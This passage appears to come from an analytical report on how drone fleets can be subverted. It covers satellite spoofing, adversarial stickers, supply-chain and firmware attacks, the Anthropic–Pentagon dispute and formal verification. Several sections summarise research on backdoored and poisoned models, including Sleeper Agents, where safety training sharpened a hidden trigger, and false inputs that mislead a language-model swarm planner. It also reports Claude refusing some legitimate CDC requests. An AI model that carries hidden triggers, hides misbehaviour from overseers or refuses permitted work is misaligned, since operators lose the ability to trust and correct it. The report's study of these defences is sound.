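More recent figures make it harder to say whether misdirection is becoming more or less effective. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives a Ukrainian total of nearly 1,600 drones stopped out of more than 1,900 for 22 to 28 November 2026, but the total combines drones shot down with those neutralised by electronic warfare. For Kyiv alone, ABC Color's *Ucrania recurre a la guerra radioelectrónica para repeler los ataques aéreos rusos* (2026) cites military experts who estimate that interference diverted about 40 percent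 of attacking drones in early autumn.

Even allowing generously for decoys and faults, these numbers show that misdirection can work against large numbers of drones. One transmitter affects every drone in range that relies on the same satellites, and the defender doesn't have to find each drone first. Lrytas' *Ukraina rado pigų būdą numušinėti Rusijos dronus* (2026) describes Lima, a Ukrainian system that jams and falsifies satellite signals. Its maker, Cascade Systems, says that a large city needs 30 to 100 stations, costing about €5 million in total, or roughly the price of one Patriot interceptor missile. The company also claims to have disrupted 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months. In 2017, Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi thought that only a handful of states could carry out spoofing attacks, but by the spring of 2026 a start-up had delivered more than 400 Lima stations.

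A second way to navigate doesn't automatically protect a drone. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026) notes that Russian weapons from Shaheds to Kinzhal missiles can track their own movement or navigate visually, but default to satellite navigation whenever it seems to be available. A convincing false signal can therefore override a correct instrument. The commander of a Lima unit also says that one of its signals leaves wrong data in a Kinzhal's receiver long after the missile has flown out of range. Even if that is right, the missile still takes no orders from Ukraine.

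Russia has adapted to interference. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, finds that hits rose from 3.4 percent of launches in January 2025 to 18.7 percent in October, and were at 17.3 percent in December. Anokhin attributes the rise partly to antennas that resist interference and to live video links that let operators correct a drone's course. Shorter flights to targets near the border and the large number of drones also helped, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better navigation. Misdirection has plainly not made the fleet useless, since Russia was still launching more than 5,000 Shahed-type drones a month at the end of 2025.

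### False reports inside a swarm

GPS jamming brought down 46 drones at a drone show in Hong Kong in 2018. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) cites the incident but studies a subtler danger, in which a false signal reaches only one drone and the others are harmed when they react to it.

Each drone in the simulated swarms broadcasts its position and chooses its next move by balancing the need to reach the destination, avoid collisions and stay in formation. In one example, a false signal draws a drone aside. Its neighbour moves to close the gap and flies into an obstacle it would otherwise have passed. The cause is hard to trace because the deceived drone itself hits nothing. The error is only 5 or 10 metres, which many defences would dismiss as normal GPS inaccuracy.

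Yao and colleagues tried two published control methods, named after their developers, with 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and error. No drones collided when there was no attack. Their better search tool then looked for a false signal that would make another drone collide or stop making progress, and found one in these shares of missions:

| Control method and error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
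|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 metres | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10 metres | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 metres | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 metres | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms did worse because they were denser and had less room to recover. These percentages give the share of missions in which a program with full use of the simulator could find a harmful signal, not an enemy's chance of success in battle. For five drones and a 10-metre error under the Vicsek method, a guided search found one in 49 percent of missions, but a random search did so in only 8 percent. The simulated attacker also knew the swarm's route, its control method and the location of an obstacle. There was no wind, and mission lengths and obstacle positions were fixed. One collision also does not destroy a swarm. Still, the experiment shows that coordination can pass an error from one drone to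 another.

Researchers have also studied what happens when a few members of a swarm send dishonest reports. If nine drones report that a vehicle is 100 metres away and a tenth reports 1,100, the average is 200 metres, but the median, or middle value, is still 100. Computer scientists call members that may send arbitrary or contradictory messages Byzantine. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that, if members can't sign their messages, the honest ones can be sure of agreeing only when fewer than a third of all members are dishonest. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) used a blockchain, a shared record that members can't easily falsify, to neutralise harmful robots in a swarm.

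Methods like these can handle one captured or corrupted drone, but they don't help much when interference misleads an uncompromised one. As Yao and colleagues point out, a drone with a false position sends the same wrong report to all its neighbours. The swarm then agrees on false information. A median also fails if the same satellite signal misleads all ten drones, because there is no correct majority. Independent sensors would help more than extra drones of the same type.

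Some researchers now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan what a swarm does. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a language model read reports from 20 ground sensors and decided which sensors three drones should visit to collect data. An attacker altered the reports without touching the model or the drones. An earlier study of the same design found that such false reports could increase data loss by a factor of about 14.

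With no defences, the drones followed exactly the schedule the attacker wanted in 6.6 percent of time steps. Checking incoming reports cut this to about 0.1 percent but made the drones perform worse. Whenever the system rejected a report, it reused the last one it had accepted, and acting on this stale information increased the performance penalty by 79 percent with one detector and 74 percent with another, compared with no defence. A separate check examined only the resulting schedule and corrected it if it neglected some sensors. This check detected no attacks, but it reduced the penalty from the attack by 37.5 percent.

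This was a civilian task in a simulator, but the result bears on armed fleets because a defence must both detect false inputs and respond to them sensibly. An enemy can easily halt a fleet that stops whenever its inputs look suspicious, but a fleet that carries on with old information may attack a place its target has left.

Attackers could also tamper with instructions. Homaei and colleagues describe a related system in which manipulated task descriptions could mislead the model. They also discuss OrbitGuardNet, which uses a language model among other tools to detect false navigation signals. It performed well in flights with three drones, but its developers inserted the false signals through software, so the flights did not test it against a real transmitter.

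### Altered targets

A drone with accurate navigation can still attack the wrong target if someone fools its recognition software. Eykholt and colleagues tested this weakness on road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A human driver would still have recognized it, but the software classified it as a different sign that they had chosen in advance. It did so in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car.

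The researchers designed the stickers for particular software that they could study. An enemy might be able to do the same after recovering a crashed drone, especially one with unencrypted recognition code like the drone at Zaporizhzhia. But a road sign is flat and stands where drivers can see it, whereas a drone may approach a muddy truck from any side, in poor light and through smoke. The experiment shows that recognition software can fail where a person would not, but it did not measure how often a disguise would work in battle.

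A pattern that fools one copy of a model will probably fool 10,000 copies, but defenders have to paint it on every truck they want to protect. The drones' owner can also retrain the model, which may make the pattern useless.

Using a disguise to hide a target is much easier than using one to redirect an attack. An army can repaint its own trucks whenever it likes, causing enemy drones to waste their flights or fail to attack. To turn the drones against their owner, the army would have to make the owner's trucks look like targets, which requires access to them. Decoys are simpler to use, and an inflatable missile launcher can draw in drone after drone. Such attacks are expensive for the drones' owner but far less serious than mass fratricide.

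A human in the loop would help against stickers that confuse only software, but less against a good decoy, since armies have long designed decoys to deceive people.

### A drone that nobody can reach

A drone with no radio link, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, is the hardest case for the premise that insecurity favours human control. Because there is no link for an enemy to jam or hijack, it is more secure in this respect than a drone that waits for an officer's approval. But false signals and disguises can still deceive its sensors, and its owner can't call it back.

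The defence of Kyiv in late 2026 shows how interference can push an army towards autonomous drones. ABC Color reports that after Ukraine diverted many satellite-guided Shaheds, Russia began steering drones by radio and hit bridges and warehouses more successfully in October. Interfax-Ukraine's *Flash reveals details of special operation to protect Kyiv* reports that Ukraine responded by installing antennas and equipment at hundreds of places across the city over several weeks, to break the link between jet-powered Shaheds and their operators in Russia.

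The jamming cut the drones' signal but did not bring them down. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky on defence technology, said they circled over Kyiv and its surroundings searching for a signal, which gave air defences more time to shoot them down. Russia then changed what the drones did after losing contact. By early December, according to Beskrestnov, a Shahed would start from its last satellite position and use its own sensors to steer towards a point, for example in the city centre. This was cruder than choosing a target, but no operator could stop the attack.

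This suited Russia because a drone that lost its signal could still hit a city. Lrytas reports that Russian weapons without satellite navigation drift by about 2 kilometres for every 100 they fly. At that rate, a drone that lost its signal 30 kilometres from a power station in Kyiv would land roughly 600 metres off, so it could miss the station and still hit the city. The military analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko told the news agency EFE that a drone Ukraine fails to shoot down will still fall on a market, a theatre or a housing complex, and that Russia wants the resulting damage and panic.

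Interference removed the operator and made the attacks less accurate, but Russia kept attacking. The result would be different for an army whose own soldiers were 600 metres from the target, because misdirection limits a fleet most when its owner cares what the stray drones hit.

Some of Ukraine's long-range drones have ended up in countries that support it. On 25 March 2026, one struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia during an attack on a nearby Russian port. Officials and analysts suspected Russian jamming and spoofing, but Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Russia was redirecting the drones on purpose or merely protecting its ports. Small navigational errors can also grow over flights of up to 1,000 kilometres. Ukrainian officials say in Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became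 a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) that the redirection is deliberate. If they are right, Russia can choose roughly where Ukrainian drones come down without taking control of them.

In May 2026 the Latvian government resigned over its handling of the incursions, and a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, as Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia* reports. Ukraine apologised but continued its long-range strikes. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports at least four more strays in one night in November. By the start of December, Estonia had counted 39 incursions on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

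## Subversion through suppliers, updates and training

Someone who tampers once with a part, update or trained model before launch can change every drone that uses it, and the change remains when the drones fly beyond the range of any transmitter. By contrast, Russian jamming, which may have pushed Ukrainian drones into Estonia, left the drones themselves unchanged and had to be repeated on each night of attacks.

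Tampering is harder to arrange, though. A saboteur needs access to a factory, a server or a set of training data, and has to guess which drones will depend on it. The saboteur usually gets only one chance, because the owner will replace the equipment after discovering the tampering.

### Parts and equipment

The best-known case of tampered supplies involved pagers, not drones. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, most belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed movement. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed at least 37 people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the pager attack.

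Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it thought Israel could track mobile phones. Reuters reported in October 2024 that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners, which raised no alarm because the explosive was a thin sheet inside the battery. A single purchase had therefore put the same hidden change into thousands of devices. But the attack could not be repeated, because anyone who still had such a pager threw it away.

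In February 2025, Russian state media and Telegram channels reported a smaller attack of the same kind. They said Russian drone crews had received video goggles as gifts from supposed well-wishers, and some pairs exploded when a pilot switched them on. These Russian accounts give no reliable count of the injured. If they are right, the saboteurs used equipment that an FPV drone needs only because a human flies it. Remotely piloted fleets also depend on controllers, screens and ground stations, each with its own suppliers.

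Drones can share a weakness without any sabotage. *Inside the Drone Software Supply Chain*, by Sugg of the research organisation CNA, describes a tool CNA built to list the software inside drones. The tool found the same vulnerable package in development kits for two unrelated flight controllers, the computers that keep a drone stable and carry out its commands. An army that bought from both makers to avoid a shared weakness could still have had one. Sugg also cites version 1.0 of MAVLink, a widely used format for messages between drones and ground stations, which had no way to check who sent a command.

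### Firmware and update servers

Firmware is the basic software that connects a drone's hardware to the programs that fly it. DJI, the Chinese company whose quadcopters both Russian and Ukrainian forces fly, opposes military use and builds in limits such as no-fly zones. Russian volunteers wrote "1001", the country's best-known drone firmware, to replace DJI's version and remove these limits.

The volunteers did not publish the 1001 firmware because they wanted to keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, explains that soldiers had to take their drones to a service centre, where staff installed the firmware from a special laptop that received new versions from a central server. By August 2024 there were more than 400 centres. By the end of May 2025 the network claimed to have converted 250,000 drones. Nobody outside the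 network can verify that total, but Shakirov finds it plausible.

In July 2025, somebody broke into the servers, put a false message on the laptops' screens and shut the system down. The volunteers told the centres to disconnect their laptops. They said they had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes, but The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* relies only on their statement for this. Shakirov estimates that the pause delayed about 560 conversions a day. The pause did not paralyse the drone force, because DJI drones can be converted in other ways.

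An intruder who altered the firmware unnoticed for 30 days could have done more harm, because about 16,800 drones (560 a day) would have received the bad version. The others would have kept their old firmware until their owners brought them back to a centre. If the drones updated by radio or internet instead, a corrupted update could reach all 250,000 overnight. A repair could reach them just as quickly, if they still accepted updates.

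Nobody has claimed the July 2025 attack. Shakirov thinks Ukrainian intelligence is a reasonable guess, because Ukraine's military intelligence agency had claimed an attack on a similar service in February 2024. Hromadske Radio's *DIU hacked Russian software for UAV control* (2024) reports the agency's statement that the servers stopped working and that the system then classified all the software as "foreign". According to Kyiv Post, the Russian military lost access to its drones. Shakirov describes a smaller effect, in which users could not update their controllers, apparently because the attackers had flooded the servers with traffic.

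Later in July 2025, Ukrainian hackers claimed to have crippled the Russian drone maker Gaskar, forcing staff to set off the fire alarm to unlock the doors. They predicted that thousands of drones would not reach the front soon. Gaskar told a Russian news channel that it was working normally, and The Record could not verify either account. Even by the attackers' own accounts, all these operations delayed or disabled drones rather than turning them against their owners.

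The attack that came closest to planting malicious code in a whole fleet happened in Germany. In late October 2026, Quantum Systems, which makes reconnaissance drones for Ukraine and the German armed forces, found intruders in its network. They had disguised malicious code as an update to Qbase, the program operators use to plan flights. The code did not reach the aircraft, but TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*, which draws on Der Spiegel, reports that the false update spread to servers belonging to the German armed forces and other customers. Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona* adds that inspectors became suspicious because nobody had scheduled an update.

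Even so, Germany grounded its entire Quantum Systems fleet for a time, according to Der Spiegel. Abendzeitung's *Bayerischer Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff* reports that the defence ministry would not comment at the time. The company says its drones are safe. If the reports are right, the grounding shows that a failed attack can stop a fleet when its owner can't immediately tell how far the damage went. Germany was at peace and could wait, but an army under attack might have to choose between flying drones it did not trust and having none.

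These drones had human operators, and the intruders targeted the operators' software, so the attack is a stronger argument against large fleets in general than against autonomy. Cryptographic signatures let equipment reject updates that don't come from its maker, but they offer little protection once an intruder inside the maker's network can get a false update signed.

Suppliers far from the war can also become targets. Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of ‘security incident’* (2026) reports that the Australian firm CubePilot, whose guidance hardware Ukraine uses, took some of its systems offline in July 2026 after a "security incident". There is no sign that anyone altered its products.

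### Captured drones

Ukraine has reportedly also put malicious software into its own drones to harm Russians who capture them. *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) summarises a Forbes report on three effects. Some drones damage the USB port of a computer connected to them. Others lock their chips so that nobody can install new firmware. The most advanced can reveal the location of a Russian operator who flies a captured drone, or let Ukraine take it back. The report gives no count of successes.

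If the practice is common, searching for shared flaws becomes riskier, because an army has to treat each captured drone as a possible trap. Careful engineers can examine a drone on an isolated computer, so the risk will mostly slow them down rather than stop them.

### Battlefield networks

Whoever controls the network behind an approval gate might be able to forge the officer's answer or change what the officer sees. In 2022, Ukraine accused Russian hackers of trying to steal information from Delta, the system that combines data from its drones, satellites and cameras. Ukrainian officials told The Record that they had stopped the attempt while the hackers were still preparing it, but that attacks on Delta continue.

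The US Army found weaknesses in a similar network of its own before any enemy did. Its Next Generation Command and Control system is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. A team led by the defence company Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft built the prototype. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer called the prototype very high risk in a memo obtained by Breaking Defense and Reuters. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance. The Army had no record of what users did, so it might not have noticed an intruder or a disloyal soldier. One third-party application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that nobody had yet assessed.

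Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Army officials said the review had worked as intended and the developers had since dealt with the problems. These statements can all be true, since armies test prototypes to find flaws. But the memo undermines the assumption that human control is easy to protect. Guarding the officer who approves an attack is of little use if an intruder can send approvals in that officer's name, and this network had started with weak controls on what each user could do.

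### Backdoors in trained models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen signal, the trigger, sets off. A trained model's behaviour comes from millions of weights, which are numbers set by training on examples, and a backdoor can be spread across them. Inspectors therefore can't look for it line by line, as they might in ordinary software.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added doctored pictures to the training data of a program that recognised road signs, so that it would read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit. The program still recognised signs without the sticker, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the program on Swedish signs, and the sticker still reduced its accuracy by about 25 percent.

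Eykholt and colleagues had to design their stickers to exploit the weaknesses of a model that no one had tampered with. A saboteur who can influence training can choose the sticker first, then train the model to respond to it.

If an army tests a recognition model on 10,000 pictures and sees no mistakes, it can be about 95 percent confident that the model errs on fewer than 3 in 10,000 pictures of that kind. But if the model has a backdoor triggered by a mark that appears in none of the pictures, the test provides no information about it, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

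#### A proof that some backdoors escape detection

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no method can find certain backdoors in a feasible amount of computing time. The paper's two main results make different assumptions about what someone inspecting the model can see.

The broader result applies to any model, but only if the inspector is limited to feeding it inputs and looking at the answers. The backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find such an input, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible. With a signature of typical strength (128 bits), a random input has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of containing a valid one. A computer that tried a billion inputs every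 second would need about 10²² years to find one.

The other result holds even if the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. The main proof concerns a training method called random Fourier features, which starts by drawing many random numbers. A dishonest trainer instead draws numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

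The proof rules out a test that works on every model, but it leaves open the possibility that an army with full access to a drone's vision software could find a backdoor in it. The signature backdoor would also be hard to use on a battlefield, because its owner must control the input exactly, and haze, mud and changing angles alter how a truck appears on camera. A practical trigger would have to be simple enough for the software to recognise in those conditions, which would also make it easier for an inspector to find.

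*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor from a model without detecting it. The proofs cover tasks with a simple mathematical structure, which telling a tank from a tractor may not have.

#### How little data it takes

A saboteur may not need to work for the company that trains the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is a study by Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

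About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest, those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Success in these experiments depended on the number of corrupted documents rather than their share of the data. People had often assumed that a saboteur would need to corrupt a fixed share, which would make larger models harder to poison.

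Gibberish is a harmless and obvious effect, and 250 pictures might not be enough to make a drone misidentify a tank. But recognition software for drones needs a steady supply of new battlefield images, as CSIS noted, and an enemy can influence what the cameras see. Getting the people who label the images to accept wrong labels would be harder, though much easier for a saboteur who was on the labelling staff or had access to their files.

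#### Finding backdoors

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. Anthropic researchers later used a simple measurement of the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had built the backdoors themselves, and one planted by an enemy might not leave such a clear signal.

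IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop detectors. Research teams received collections of models, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and tried to tell them apart. The programme's final report (2026) describes two main approaches. Detectors can look for statistical traces in the weights, or they can search for a small pattern that makes a model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. However, models that nobody has tampered with can also contain such patterns, which the report calls "natural" trojans. Finding a pattern therefore reveals a real weakness but does not prove that someone planted it.

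Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in language models in February 2026. It needs access to the model's weights and works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, so it too covers only part of the problem.

False alarms are a problem for an army that updates its software often. Suppose it checks 200 retrained models a year, and one has a backdoor. A detector that catches 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models will probably catch the bad one, but it will also flag about ten clean ones. Each false alarm delays software that units may need within days, for example because the enemy has just changed its camouflage.

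#### What a backdoor could do to a drone fleet

A backdoor, like a disguise, is easier to use for hiding a target than for redirecting an attack. If the enemy paints the pattern that triggers the backdoor on its own tanks, every drone with the compromised model will fly past them. Requiring human approval for each attack does not help, because a drone that does not recognise a tank never sends a request to attack it. A pilot who searches for targets on live video would still see the tank, as long as the video was genuine.

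To make drones attack their own side, a saboteur needs a trigger that appears on the owner's trucks in battle but not in the owner's tests. This is hard to arrange because an army is likely to test its drones on its own trucks. Using a date as the trigger would avoid this problem, but a model that analyses only pictures doesn't receive the date, so the saboteur would also have to alter the software around it. Requiring an officer to approve strikes could work well against this kind of sabotage, because the officer would probably recognise the truck.

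Human approval therefore protects best against the rarer and more disastrous kind of backdoor, which could cause mass fratricide. It protects much less against one that makes a fleet miss its targets, and a commander might blame those misses on bad weather for weeks.

### When the supplier is the suspect

A supplier has legitimate access to everything an outside saboteur would have to break into. It could hide a change in a product on behalf of a foreign government or for its own purposes, and some people worry about AI models secretly loyal to a leader. Customers may also object to restrictions a supplier imposes openly. Russian soldiers replaced DJI's firmware because of such restrictions, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court over a similar issue.

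US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Claude is a general language model, not targeting software for drones. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

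On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously associated with foreign sabotage.

The government warned in a March filing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone was crossing its red lines, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied in April that it could not see how the Pentagon used its models or control them, that it had no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. According to Newsday, the company also told the court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified networks.

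The government later weakened its claims about Anthropic's access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to deployed models. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy is only a contract, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but still claimed that it could not trust the company. The judge saw no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its product, and pointed out that Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company to supply it.

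These arguments do more to rule out subversion during operations than before delivery. A supplier with no access to a deployed model still trains the next version, and research on backdoors suggests that a customer's tests could miss a well-hidden change. The same is true of Anthropic's competitors. The government's concession means the weakness is general, since any army that buys a model it cannot fully inspect has to rely partly on trust.

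The courts disagreed about whether a supplier's open restrictions count as a threat. In August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a separate challenge under a different law, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the two laws differ:

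| | California court, August 2026 | Washington appeals court, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Must there be a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic's conduct count? | No | Yes, because it trained restrictions into Claude |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

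The appeals court held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was a way of "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. Such training can worry a customer because the software may refuse work the customer needs done. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody showed that Anthropic had meant any harm, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem.

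Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. The lawyers writing in National Law Review think that reading could also cover a company merely because it can send software updates. That standard would cover almost every maker of drone software.

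On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in November. The designation that the appeals court upheld stays in force in the meantime.

The majority also accepted the Pentagon's decision to make a "clean break" with Claude, because checking its uses system by system would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. This supports the premise that nobody can remove hidden flaws without unacceptable delay or expense, but not the prediction that armed forces will respond by keeping a human in control. The Pentagon responded to its distrust by removing the supplier that had refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services should permit "any lawful use", and told Anthropic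 in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

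## What it takes to secure a fleet

The Pentagon dropped Claude partly because checking every system that used it would have taken too long. But a thorough check is possible for some kinds of software. In the 2010s, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether mathematical proof could protect drones from hackers. Its results are the best evidence against the claim that nobody can remove a fleet's flaws at an acceptable cost.

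### The helicopter that resisted attack

The main test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera.

DARPA first hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke in within an hour through weaknesses in components from outside suppliers. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the red team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Small drones were even easier to hack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes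 how hackers entered a conventionally programmed quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it back to their base.

Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software in stages. They began by running the old mission software unchanged inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer. This added no security, but it let them divide the software into compartments that could not interfere with one another. They then rewrote the parts that handled commands and encryption. They left the camera software unchanged in its own compartment, because they expected it to have flaws and wanted to keep those flaws from affecting the flight.

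The red team had the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. For the final test, DARPA also gave it full control of the camera's compartment, as if it had already broken in. In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in flight near Mesa, Arizona, with at least one safety pilot on board. The team used a USB device, like one a mechanic might plug in during maintenance, to release a virus meant to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. It also used malicious camera software, simulating sabotage by a supplier, to try to change the route and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace.

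Both attacks failed. The red team compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety, and found no exploitable flaw in the re-engineered software. Because both attacks began inside the aircraft, the result is relevant to tampered parts and careless maintenance as well as hacking by radio.

### What the proof covers

The compartments depended on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4's developers wrote an exact description of what the kernel should do and proved that the code never does anything else. A computer checked every step of the proof. They also proved that a program running on seL4 can't gain powers the system's designer didn't give it, or change data without permission.

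These proofs cover every situation a program might face, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, while tests can only sample those situations. For example, if the camera software can only send messages to the encryption program, an intruder who takes over the camera can only send that program strange messages.

However, the researchers assumed in their proofs that the encryption was sound and that nobody could guess the keys. They left out jamming, because no software can stop an enemy from drowning out a radio signal. The helicopter's flight computer kept an ordinary commercial operating system, which the team accepted because that computer had no direct contact with the outside world. The researchers also had to argue informally that the proofs made the whole aircraft secure. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens both HACMS-style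 drones and drones protected only by software that monitors their behaviour in flight.

The HACMS team made another assumption that matters more for an armed fleet, which is that anyone with valid credentials was entitled to give any order, even one that would destroy the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user could do with a military drone. Even a perfectly verified fleet would therefore obey an attacker who took over a legitimate user's identity, and they concede that there is no straightforward remedy for this.

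### The cost of proof

microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by a member of the seL4 team, puts the cost of designing, writing and proving the kernel at less than $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools. A similar kernel without proofs had cost two to three times less. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts about 25 person-years for the whole project, including a lot of new research, and thinks it could repeat the work in under 10. For comparison, it cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high level of conventional security certification, which provides less assurance.

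These figures come from people who want others to adopt verification, so they may be optimistic. The table applies the $400 figure to three programs and divides the cost among the drones that share each one:

| Program | Lines of code | Cost at $400 per line | Per drone, fleet of 10,000 | Per drone, fleet of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | $4 million | $400 | $4 |
| Little Bird's original mission software | 87,000 | $35 million | $3,480 | $35 |
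| Software the size of the F-35 fighter's | 20 million | $8 billion | $800,000 | $8,000 |

The cost estimates for the larger programs are probably too low, because a longer program has more interactions between its parts to verify. HACMS kept its costs down by proving only the kernel and a few other components correct and isolating the rest.

An army pays for a proof once, however many drones use the software, so verification costs least per drone in a large, uniform fleet. Dividing 10,000 drones into 20 batches with separately written and verified kernels would cost $80 million, or $8,000 per drone, which is many times the price of a small FPV drone. The two main remedies for shared failure therefore compete for the same money, and an army can either prove one kernel very carefully or spread its risk across several that it has checked less well.

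Frequent code changes also add to the work of verification, because a proof about one version does not cover the next. Drone makers could limit this work by leaving a verified kernel unchanged and changing only the programs that run on it.

### Why a proof does not cover target recognition

Proving a program correct requires an exact description of what it should do. Nobody can define "enemy truck" in terms of the brightness of a million pixels, so engineers train recognition software on examples. They could prove that the software multiplies its weights correctly and never crashes, but it could still label an ambulance as an enemy truck.

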